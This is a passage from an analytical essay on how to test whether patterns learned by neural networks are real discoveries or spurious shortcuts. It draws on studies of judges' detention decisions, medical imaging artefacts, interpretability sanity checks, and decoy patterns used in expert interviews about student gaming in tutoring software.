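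Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked whether the network had merely rediscovered familiar influences. They had people rate the defendants' photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already studied: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. But a list of known influences is never complete, so they also paid people to guess which of two defendants, matched on gender, race and approximate age, a judge had jailed. People can base a guess on anything they recognise in a face, including things they could not put into words, so the guesses capture some unstated knowledge without relying on anyone's account of their own thinking.

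People guessed correctly 51.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. Their guesses, together with age, gender, race and the rated traits, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. The remaining variation could have been error, so Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the network still helped to predict the judges' actual decisions after controlling for all of these factors. It did, and the estimated effect of its prediction fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

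This showed that the network had found a pattern, but not what the pattern was. The network's weights couldn't reveal it because they apply to individual pixels. Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate realistic faces and alter them gradually until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. This produced pairs of faces that differed mainly in whatever the first network used to make its predictions.

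They asked outsiders to interpret the pairs because, as they point out, a researcher who looks at such images may see whatever their own imagination suggests, as people do with inkblots. The participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, learned the right answer each time, and then described the difference. Accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of the 54 participants mentioned some version of how well groomed the person looked.

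Another group then rated the real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the process with pairs matched for grooming. This time about 22% of the comments referred to how heavy or full the face was. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced. In a separate experiment with artificial faces, people acting as judges showed the same preferences, which suggests but does not prove that these features influence real judges.

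Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure cannot produce a concept people do not yet have, because people have to name the discovery. The same limit applies to experts who think aloud about a gaming pattern. They can recognise a new sign of a motive they understand, but they may have nothing to say about behaviour for which they have no concept.

Ludwig and Mullainathan questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to find out whether the two features were new to people in the courts. They first asked how judges decide whom to detain. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance apart from race. The staff then made 360 guesses about pairs of real mug shots, and the researchers waited until afterwards to ask which aspects of appearance mattered. Grooming came up in a few answers, and something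 like a heavy face came up in one.

The order of these steps is worth copying because people who have just read a pattern may sincerely believe they always knew it. Participants in Bem and McConnell's experiment misremembered their earlier opinions in a similar way. If researchers ask an open question first, they can check such a claim against the answer.

The guesses also provided a numerical test. If the staff and the network were using the same information, combining them would predict judges' decisions little better than either did alone. If they were using different information, their contributions would add up. The table shows the share of the variation in judges' decisions that each accounted for:

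| Used to predict the decision | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Staff guesses | 1.65% |
| Network's prediction | 1.66% |
| Both | 3.38% |
| Grooming and heavy face | 1.31% |
| Grooming, heavy face and staff guesses | 2.46% |

The first two figures add up to 3.31%, almost exactly the figure for the combination, so the staff and the network seem to have relied on different things. The evidence is less clear for the two named features. If the staff knew nothing about them, the features and the guesses together should have accounted for 2.96%, but they accounted for 2.46%. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider these figures similar, but the gap is more than a third of what the two features explain, which suggests that the staff had some feeling for at least one of them. That feature is more likely to be grooming, since several people mentioned it and its estimated effect shrank by a fifth after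 allowing for the guesses, compared with 8% for a heavy face. None of these estimates is precise, because there were only 360 guesses.

These results concern 15 people who work on the defence side, none of them judges. A judge might already have known that a neat appearance helps.

In a similar test for gaming, a second expert could list the signs of gaming they know, then label the clips without seeing the first expert's labels or the learned patterns. If a pattern still helped to predict the first expert's labels after accounting for the second expert's, the second expert was evidently not using it fully, if at all. In the study of judges, such a result counts as a discovery because the researchers wanted to understand the judges' habits. In the study of gaming, the pattern might be a sign that only the first expert had noticed, or it might just be that expert's labelling habit. To tell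 which, researchers would need evidence about the students that does not come from either expert's labels.

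## When a pattern counts as spurious, and whether experts notice

If a pattern only reproduces one expert's labelling habit, the fourth premise is false, because the pattern doesn't reflect gaming itself. The premise can also fail because the pattern matches some gaming clips by chance, is an artifact of data collection, or reflects a real association that has another explanation. Each failure needs its own test, and experts are much better placed to notice some than others.

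### Four ways to predict the label for the wrong reason

The gaming examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of pattern | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | An odd sequence occurs in three training clips, and one of them happens to be gaming | Count the matches among clips that played no part in training |
| Shortcut from data collection | Faulty keyboards in one classroom log a single answer twice, and students in that class game a lot | Look at clips from other classrooms |
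| Confounded | Students who know little algebra ask for more hints, and they also game more | Compare students with similar knowledge |
| Labelling habit | The expert judges any clip that opens with a help request more harshly | Have someone else label the clips without seeing the first labels |

A pattern that matches only a few clips can pass a precision threshold by chance. About 6% of clips are gaming, so if a pattern unrelated to gaming matches three clips, there is roughly a 17% chance that at least one of them is gaming. The pattern would then have a precision of at least 0.33, enough to pass the threshold of 0.3 that Pinto and Paquette used. If it matched ten clips, at least four would have to be gaming, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. An expert cannot tell from reading a pattern how many clips it matched.

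Confounded patterns are a borderline case, because the association may be real and may hold in other schools. A teacher could use hint requests to predict better than chance which students will game. But if the teacher discouraged hints to reduce gaming, the students who needed help would lose it and the others might go on gaming. The pattern is useful for prediction but misleading as a description of gaming or a guide to action.

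### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 of patients without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate the two groups by any consistent difference between the sources, such as how staff positioned the patients.

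The networks did well on held-out images from the sources they were trained on but lost half their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly on images from the other sources.

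A difference in labelling could also have explained the drop. The published X-rays may have shown obvious disease, whereas a Spanish patient could count as positive because of a laboratory test even if the lungs looked clear. To check, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler models.

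Maps of the regions that most influenced the predictions often highlighted laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body on an X-ray. These markers differed in style between the sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers then trained another network to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

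DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. A marker of the style more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other style lowered them. Any cut-and-paste edit might disturb a network, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect. To test shoulder position, they moved the part of the image around the collarbones to the top edge, which also raised the predicted odds.

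These edits show that the networks used the markers and the position of the shoulders, but not that either is spurious. To conclude that the markers are spurious, one also has to know that a letter on an X-ray has nothing to do with infection. Any radiologist knows this, so an interview would probably have exposed the markers at once. The outline of the heart is harder to judge, because a radiologist could imagine a medical reason for it to matter.

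Some shortcuts also work on data from a different hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the difference in patient positioning was present in both. Part of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts, which limits what replication on new data can prove. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

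### Searching for artefacts nobody has thought of

Researchers often don't know which artefact to look for, so Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) search for unusual model behaviour in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. For each image, they calculate how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the prediction. They then compare these contributions between every pair of images and plot images with similar contributions close together. If a group of images lies apart from the rest, the network may be treating them differently because of an artefact, so a person checks what they have in common.

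One of the datasets Pahde and colleagues used was ISIC2019, a public collection of skin images. Some show coloured plasters, mostly near benign lesions, and others show rulers or pen marks beside malignant ones. In a network trained to detect melanoma, the method isolated a group of images with rulers. A simpler version, which compared the pixels that mattered to each prediction, scattered the ruler images across the plot. They concluded that the ruler artefact was too complex for the simpler version to detect. When they grouped the network's internal features instead of the images, they found features that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

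They also tested the method on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They planted the artefact themselves by adding static noise to the first second of one channel in recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle. The method found the noise, which shows that it can detect this kind of artefact, but not that ordinary ECG collections contain one.

Artefacts that a network uses all the time can be harder to find than rare ones. Pahde and colleagues report that these artefacts, such as the planted noise, may not stand out clearly as outliers, and that it can help to also examine the network's typical ways of reaching a prediction. Unusual behaviour may also be a medically valid response to a rare kind of case, so the researchers want domain experts to inspect the groups before anyone calls them spurious.

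Once someone has identified a few images with rulers, the software can look for the rest. It fits a direction **h** in the network's internal activity that separates images with rulers from images without them, and gives every other image a score:

*s* = **h** · **a**(*x*)

Here **a**(*x*) is the network's internal activity for image *x*, and a higher score means the image is more likely to contain a ruler. People check the highest-scoring images, correct any wrong labels and refit the direction. An expert's remark about one image can therefore lead researchers to many others with the same artefact.

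A simpler first step for the gaming network would be to list the clips that match each pattern and count how many come from the same problem, classroom or student. If 18 of a pattern's 20 clips come from one problem, the expert should see that problem before judging the pattern.

The pen marks in the skin images are a special case because dermatologists made them, presumably on lesions that looked worrying. A network that responds to the ink is therefore partly relying on the doctor's opinion. Another dermatologist might find the pattern sensible, since a colleague's concern is a reason to worry. In the gaming data, an expert's opinion enters more directly, through the labels, so the person who labelled the clips is badly placed to notice a pattern that reflects their own opinion.

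### How a panel sorted 15 visual patterns

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues had a mixed panel judge what networks had learned from chest X-rays and photographs of eyes. The networks performed eight tasks, such as detecting cataracts and predicting whether a patient smoked. For each task, the researchers trained an image generator that could alter one visual attribute at a time and looked for the attributes that most affected the network's prediction. Automatic filtering left 42 attributes, and the panel examined 15 of them in detail.

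The panel for X-rays consisted of a radiologist with 18 years' experience, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The panel saw five animated images for each attribute, the changes in the network's prediction and a description of the dataset. The clinicians first wrote down what was changing. The social scientists added their interpretations after reading the clinicians' notes, and everyone reviewed all the notes before a joint discussion. The panel's conclusions are therefore not independent judgements, and several members also co-wrote the paper.

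Their comments divide the 15 attributes roughly as follows:

| Conclusion | Attribute, with the network's prediction in brackets |
|---|---|
| Known to clinicians (7) | Spokes in the lens and a dimmer reflection from the retina (cataract); fainter vessels on the surface of the eye (low haemoglobin); narrower retinal arteries (high blood pressure); wider retinal veins (smoking); enlarged left ventricle and wider centre of the chest (abnormal X-ray) |
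| Probably confounded or a product of the dataset (5) | Eyeliner (low haemoglobin); ring around the cornea (lower blood sugar); exposure (abnormal X-ray); upper lung volume and collarbone position (race) |
| Unexplained or possibly new (3) | Pale eyelid margin (high blood sugar); more visible vessels behind the retina (male sex); more prominent bones (race) |

One expert in each field had chosen the attributes for the panel to discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This saved time, but it may have removed both strange artefacts and strange discoveries before the panel saw them. The seven familiar attributes therefore do not show that clinicians already knew roughly half of what the networks used.

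Eyeliner is a clear case of confounding. When the generator made it thicker and darker, the network became more likely to predict low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner attribute was also associated with predictions that the patient was female. An ophthalmologist can work this out without knowing where the photographs came from. The association could easily hold in another clinic, but make-up has no effect on haemoglobin, and a network that relied on eyeliner might miss low haemoglobin in people who don't wear it.

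The ring around the cornea, known as corneal arcus, was harder to explain. The task was to predict high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Arcus becomes more common with age, and HbA1c also tends to rise. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts noted that arcus would probably go with higher HbA1c, but the network had learned to associate it with lower HbA1c.

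Researchers who knew the dataset explained the pattern. The photographs came from a programme that screened people with diabetes for eye disease and referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained tended to be healthier. The researchers checked this explanation against plots of HbA1c and eye disease by age. Ophthalmologists who understood arcus but didn't know about the referrals could have rejected the pattern as backwards or invented a biological reason for it.

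The panel's domain knowledge also led it to a wrong prediction about the position of the collarbones. Collarbones appear higher on X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine. Black patients are hospitalised at higher rates, so the panel expected higher collarbones to make the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black, but they made it less likely. A possible reason is that images taken with the beam entering from the front, as it does with portable machines, made up 75.9% of the images of White patients in this dataset but only 68.9% of those of Black patients. Lang and colleagues say that a complete explanation would need further investigation.

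A plausible explanation can also fit opposite results. The panel suggested that exposure predicted an abnormal X-ray because portable images, which doctors often order for sicker patients, vary more in exposure. Lang and colleagues link abnormality to underexposed images in the abstract but to overexposed ones in the results. According to the panel's notes, portable images can be either, so the panel's explanation would fit both versions.

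The pale eyelid margin is one of the more interesting possible discoveries. The panel suggested it might be a subtle sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. But cosmetics, medication and irritants could also affect the eyelid. The network's performance is another reason for caution. Lang and colleagues wanted networks that ranked a random positive case above a random negative one roughly 80% of the time or more, but the blood-sugar network did so only about 70% of the time.

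### Two dermatologists look for spurious signs

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, had dermatologists do the sorting for five systems that assess skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each system, an image generator produced pairs of similar pictures, one that the system classified as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without being told which picture was which. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The researchers analysed thousands of these pictures across the five systems.

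The differences fell into three groups:

- Dermatologists already use some of them. Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent, and others included the number of colours and a bluish-white veil.
- Some have debatable relevance. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate age or exposure to the sun, and hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is.
- Lighting and colour balance are almost certainly undesirable influences, which the researchers attribute to differences in how people took or processed the pictures.

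The dermatologists frequently noted that one picture had pinker skin. To check whether the systems responded to colour, the researchers digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images and recorded each system's predictions. Pinker images made one system more likely to predict a benign lesion and another more likely to predict a malignant one. This confirms what the dermatologists had seen. The opposite responses are also grounds for suspicion, even without medical knowledge, because the same tint cannot be a general sign of both benign and malignant lesions.

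The middle group is the most difficult to assess in an interview. An expert who hears that hair makes a lesion look benign can explain it by the lesion's location, and that explanation may be true. But the benign images in one collection may also happen to show more hair. The dermatologists' descriptions were not enough to settle this, and DeGrave and colleagues leave open whether these attributes are desirable.

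The dermatologists often noticed darker surrounding skin in the malignant pictures, especially for a system whose training images showed only light skin. The change could represent a darker skin tone or poorer lighting, and the generator does not separate the two. The researchers consider both worrying, but a developer would need to know which it was to choose the right fix.

### Why rejection does not prove that a pattern is spurious

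An expert can approve most valid patterns and still reject most of the new ones. Suppose 40 of 100 learned patterns are valid, 30 of them familiar to the expert and 10 new. If the expert approves 28 of the familiar patterns and 2 of the new ones, they have approved three-quarters of the valid patterns but rejected four-fifths of the new ones.

The medical studies suggest that this could happen. Lang and colleagues found image changes that were plainly visible but that experts could not clearly describe or explain. In the dermatology study, DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have hidden patterns peculiar to AI systems. They also found that the system that agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture looked malignant was not the most accurate one. The panel's finding about vessels behind the retina contradicts earlier research, which had suggested that these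 vessels should be less visible in men. An expert who relied on that research would have rejected the pattern, but the panel thought it deserved further study.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues more generally against treating unfamiliar features as errors. He starts from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them while people notice nothing wrong. In a famous case, a change too small to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first took such mistakes as evidence that networks had learned noise from their training images.

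Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 made that explanation less convincing. Networks trained only on adversarial images still classified ordinary new images well. When the researchers stripped the training images of features that people cannot recognise, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. At least some of those features must therefore have carried useful information.

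Buckner connects this to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so past observations alone don't explain why people expect emeralds to be green after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had served their ancestors well. Buckner accepts this as a practical reason to trust familiar features, but points out that it doesn't show unfamiliar ones will fail. An expert's feeling that a pattern makes sense has a similar limit, because it comes from experience with particular cases and may be a poor guide to others.

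He accepts that a feature can be predictive without being real. It may be an artefact, a third category besides signal and noise, which comes from the method of observation. For example, a lens flare in a photograph gives information about where the light was, although nobody at the scene would have seen the flare. But a feature is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull and dark to people.

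Buckner suggests three ways to tell an artefact from a real feature:

- Find out what produces it. Checkerboard patterns in generated images came from the step size of one operation in the network, and engineers could reduce them once they knew this.
- Analyse the same data with many different methods. A feature that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any one method.
- Try to use the feature to change the thing studied. If altering a feature of a protein led to a predictable change in how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the feature is real.

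The second test does not protect against artefacts in the data. In the COVID-19 study, a simple model and two more complex networks all performed worse on images from elsewhere, so agreement between the models would not have been reassuring. Researchers would have needed X-rays collected in a different way, as well as different networks.

The third test can reject genuine signs. Covering a rash with make-up does not cure the disease behind it, but the rash is still a symptom. Similarly, if a tutor blocked repeated answers, students might game in another way, so blocking them would not show whether repeated answers had been a sign of gaming. Buckner allows that the test may be too strict for some sciences, where researchers could instead check whether a pattern holds across a variety of situations.

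A sceptic could reply that a pattern no one understands is not yet a discovery, however well it predicts. The bird example works because people can study the birds' eyes and behaviour, which gives them evidence for the contrasts that does not depend on seeing them. A gaming pattern would need similar support from something other than the labels. Lacking that support is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it is no reason to count the pattern as spurious. Buckner would probably agree, since he also warns against blindly trusting networks that rely on features people cannot understand.

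His argument applies less directly to the gaming network than to networks that process images, because people can recognise all of the gaming network's features. Only a combination of features, or a student's reason for producing it, may be unfamiliar. An expert who rejects such a pattern should therefore say whether they know why a student who isn't gaming would behave that way or simply cannot think why a gaming student would, since only the first reason counts against the pattern.

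### What experts need to know about the data

Domain knowledge is enough to catch a feature that cannot plausibly have anything to do with the outcome, such as a letter on an X-ray. It is often enough to catch confounding too, if the common cause is familiar, as it was with eyeliner. To recognise selection or mixed sources, someone has to know who entered the dataset, who left it, and how the recording varied between groups. Neither kind of knowledge reveals a chance pattern, because the only thing wrong with it is that the matches were a coincidence.

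A teacher who has watched hundreds of students use a tutor may still not know how its log works. In the invented case of the faulty keyboards, the teacher would see an answer entered twice and reasonably suspect that the student was not reading the error message. A programmer who maintained the log might recognise the fault immediately but might not know how honest students behave. The two should look at such a pattern together, as the clinicians and the researchers who knew the dataset did with corneal arcus.

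If only one person can attend, researchers can give the expert some of the missing information. For each pattern, this could include which problems the matching clips came from, how many students and classrooms were involved, and the rule for deciding when a student is going through hints too fast. The expert should also know what the original labeller saw on the screen, because a labeller who read only a text log could not tell a student who was thinking from one who had left the room.

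More information also gives an expert more ways to explain a pattern away. The panel could think of reasons for the exposure effect to go in either direction, and a gaming expert who knows about faulty keyboards might blame them for every repeated answer. Researchers can guard against this by asking what the expert expects before showing the result, as happened with corneal arcus. If the expert then blames the keyboards, researchers can check whether the repeated answers came from the classroom with the faulty keyboards.

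## How often experts approve patterns that mean nothing

An expert who can explain away a real pattern can also find a reason for one that arose by chance. The argument's fifth premise was that the expert would probably have rejected a meaningless pattern. Approvals alone cannot confirm this, because a discerning expert and one who approves almost everything may approve mostly the same patterns.

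### What an approval is worth

Suppose a share π of the patterns in an interview are valid. The expert approves a share *a* of the valid patterns and a share *b* of the meaningless ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an approved pattern is valid:

P(valid | approved) = π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*b*)

The numerator is the share of all patterns that are valid and approved, and the denominator is the share that the expert approves, valid or not.

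Suppose 30 of 100 patterns are valid, and an expert approves 27 of the valid ones (90%). If the expert also approves half of the 70 meaningless patterns, 27 of the 62 approvals (44%) are correct. If the expert approves a tenth of the meaningless patterns, 27 of the 34 approvals (79%) are correct. If the expert approves 90% of both kinds, an approved pattern has a 30% chance of being valid, the same as before the interview.

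The answer also depends on how many patterns were valid to begin with. The expert in this table approves 90% of the valid ones:

| Share valid before the interview | Share of approvals that are correct, if the expert approves half of the meaningless patterns | The same, if the expert approves a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 30% | 44% | 79% |
| 60% | 73% | 93% |

An expert's approval is weaker evidence for a new pattern than the table suggests, because experts may reject most valid new patterns as odd. If 30% of new patterns are valid, and a strict expert approves 20% of the valid ones and 10% of the meaningless ones, an approved pattern has only a 46% chance of being valid.

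The overall approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved patterns are valid. In the example above, a lenient expert approved 62 patterns when 30 patterns were valid. A strict expert who approves a tenth of the meaningless patterns would also approve 62 if 65 were valid, and 94% of those approvals would be correct. The "majority" that Pinto reports for the gaming network could have come from either kind of expert.

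### Why a meaningless pattern can sound right

Experts can probably approve the gaming patterns more easily than most, because many feature names already suggest gaming. A pattern made of several randomly chosen feature names would often sound like gaming too.

The interview itself adds to the problem through hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. An interviewer who introduces a pattern as something a successful network learned about gaming has already suggested that it is valid. To answer, the expert only has to imagine a student who behaves this way, which is easy for someone who has watched hundreds of students.

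A simple check is whether the expert could explain the opposite pattern just as well. If a student repeats a wrong answer without reading the error message, the expert may say she is rushing. If she repeats it after reading the message, the expert may say she is ignoring the tutor and hoping it will give her the answer. Each remark is reasonable, but an expert who can explain both patterns as gaming has given no reason to believe either. Researchers could show one pattern to half of the experts and the opposite pattern to the rest, then compare the approval rates.

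Researchers have found it easier to study how readily people accept a faulty model than how readily they accept a single faulty pattern. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as spurious only if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the signal's class for more than 85% of them, and as normal only if this happened for less than 10%.

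They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew about the possible spurious signals and the other did not. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which highlights influential pixels; TCAV, which scores how much a prediction depends on named concepts; or a ranking of the training images that influenced the model most. These were the median ratings:

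| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed people who saw only predictions leaned towards recommending both sound and spurious models. SmoothGrad and TCAV made uninformed people more cautious about the spurious model, but they still rated it 3, the midpoint of the scale, which is hardly a rejection. The training images seem to have made people less enthusiastic about every model. The only people who clearly rejected the spurious model were those who knew what to look for and had TCAV.

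The explanations are partly responsible. When Adebayo and colleagues examined them separately, they found that methods like SmoothGrad often highlighted the tag even when a model did not rely on it. TCAV can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone includes tags among the concepts. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of post-hoc explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective at detecting it. Even so, a person reading an explanation can miss a signal it contains.

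A gaming expert has one advantage over these participants, because the filters show exactly what the network requires. But unlike a hospital tag, which looks out of place once someone notices it, a chance pattern made of gaming features contains nothing odd to notice.

### How selection supplies chance patterns

A meaningless filter that matches three clips has a 17% chance (1 − 0.94³) of passing the precision threshold that Pinto and Paquette used. The chance changes with the number of matches:

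| Clips matched | Gaming clips needed to pass | Chance that a meaningless filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 6 | 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2% |

If training produced 1,000 meaningless filters that each matched three clips, about 170 would pass. This is only an illustration, because Pinto and Paquette do not report how many clips each of their patterns matched. Meaningless filters may pass more often in practice than the table shows, because training adjusts each filter to fit the labels of the clips it will later be scored on. Training also restarted only the filters that fell below the threshold, so a filter could fail many times and needed to succeed only once.

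Ranking by precision favours filters that score well by chance. A filter that matches a single clip, which happens to be gaming, has a precision of 1.0. It ranks above one that matches 50 clips, 30 of them gaming, although the second is far better supported. An interviewer who shows the expert only the top-ranked filters could therefore be showing an unusually large share of flukes.

The network's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.380 on the validation clips and 0.319 on the test clips, as one would expect if some of its patterns were flukes. Judging from its precision and recall, the network flagged about 8% of the clips in both the training and test sets. So its patterns matched new clips at about the same rate but were wrong more often.

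Chance patterns could account for roughly 40% of the flags in the test set. This estimate is based on the observed precision of 0.324 and assumes that valid patterns are right about half the time on new clips, as the whole set was in training, and that chance patterns are right only 6% of the time. The true share may be lower, since even valid patterns look better on the clips that researchers used to select them than on new ones. The share of patterns that are due to chance may also differ from their share of the flags, because a few patterns may produce most of the flags.

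The test set is too small to show which patterns are flukes, because a filter that matched three training clips would match only about one test clip. The expert may therefore be the first person to judge such a pattern on anything other than the data that produced it. If the expert readily approves chance patterns, the procedure will not remove them.

### The dead salmon and other null tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, much as meaningless filters can pass a precision threshold.

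*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs the same kind of check. Before believing an explanation, researchers should apply their whole method to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. If the method gives an equally good explanation there, the original result means little. The comparison yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the explanation reflected nothing real:

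p = (1 + number of null systems that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

Here *B* is the number of null systems. With 20 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's internal activity whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, so doing better than guessing is evidently too easy a test. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

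Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that untrained networks can also yield readable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. With the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random copies overlapped. The random copies did less well when the models were small. In a control condition where a word had a different random code each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

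The explanations of the random features were not necessarily wrong. Many of these features responded to only one or a few words, and "responds to the word *river*" could describe such a feature accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the average scores did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders may still find more in a trained model than in a random one. Their result concerns what a high score proves. The judge was also a language model rather than a human expert.

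Randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the network produces a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept some components of their autoencoders at or near random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close on tests of whether single features correspond to known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and whether changing features edits the model's behaviour as intended (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

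None of this shows that gaming experts approve meaningless patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes from its framework studies of what people understand, so I am extending that framework when I treat an expert's verdict as one more step in an analysis. The extension seems natural to me because the verdict is supposed to be evidence about the pattern and could come out the same even if there were nothing to find.

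### Mixing decoys into the interview

A decoy is a pattern that researchers know to be meaningless and mix in with the learned ones. The expert's approval rate for decoys estimates *b*, the rate for meaningless patterns in general. Medical researchers have already tried something similar with human experts: the physicians who rated Ofer and colleagues' candidates unknowingly rated 35 discarded features as well. For the gaming network, there are at least three ways to make decoys:

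| Source | How to make them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the gaming labels to clips at random, then train and select filters as before | A few may match real gaming by luck |
| Untrained network | Draw filters at random, with as many features as the learned ones | Many describe something no student can do |
| Altered patterns | Change several cells of a learned pattern | The altered version may still be valid |

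Shuffled labels are the best choice for measuring how experts respond to chance patterns, because the decoys go through the same training and selection as the real patterns and are similar in length and plausibility. Random filters take less work to produce, but an expert will quickly reject one that requires a single action to be both a help request and a wrong answer, which makes the approval rate for decoys misleadingly low. Researchers should remove such impossible combinations first. They should also calculate each decoy's precision under the real labels and drop any that predict gaming.

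All three methods produce decoys that imitate chance patterns, so an expert who rejects most of them might still miss a shortcut. To test whether the expert would spot a shortcut, researchers would have to plant one, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag. For example, researchers could relabel every clip from one problem as gaming, retrain the network, and show the expert the patterns it learns from that problem.

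Neither the expert nor the interviewer should know which patterns are decoys, because an interviewer who knew might sound doubtful or wait longer for a reason. On balance, it seems better to tell the expert that the list contains decoys, but not how many. A warning may make the expert reject some valid patterns. In the study of dog-breed classifiers, warning participants about spurious signals lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 in two of the four conditions. But a warning applies equally to every pattern in the list, so the comparison remains fair, and it makes it easier for the expert to say that a pattern makes no sense.

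Decoys also make it possible to estimate how many learned patterns are valid. If *r* is the approval rate for the learned patterns, then

π = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the expert approves 28 of 40 learned patterns (70%) and would approve 90% of valid ones. The estimated share of valid patterns then depends on how many decoys the expert approves. If the expert approves 10 of 20 decoys, the formula gives an estimate of 50% valid patterns, with about 64% of the 28 approvals correct. If the expert approves only 2 of 20, the estimates rise to 75% and 96%.

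Researchers also need to estimate *a*. They could include some of the 13 expert patterns without identifying them and count how many the expert approves. But an expert who helped write those patterns may recognise them, which would make the estimate too high for new patterns.

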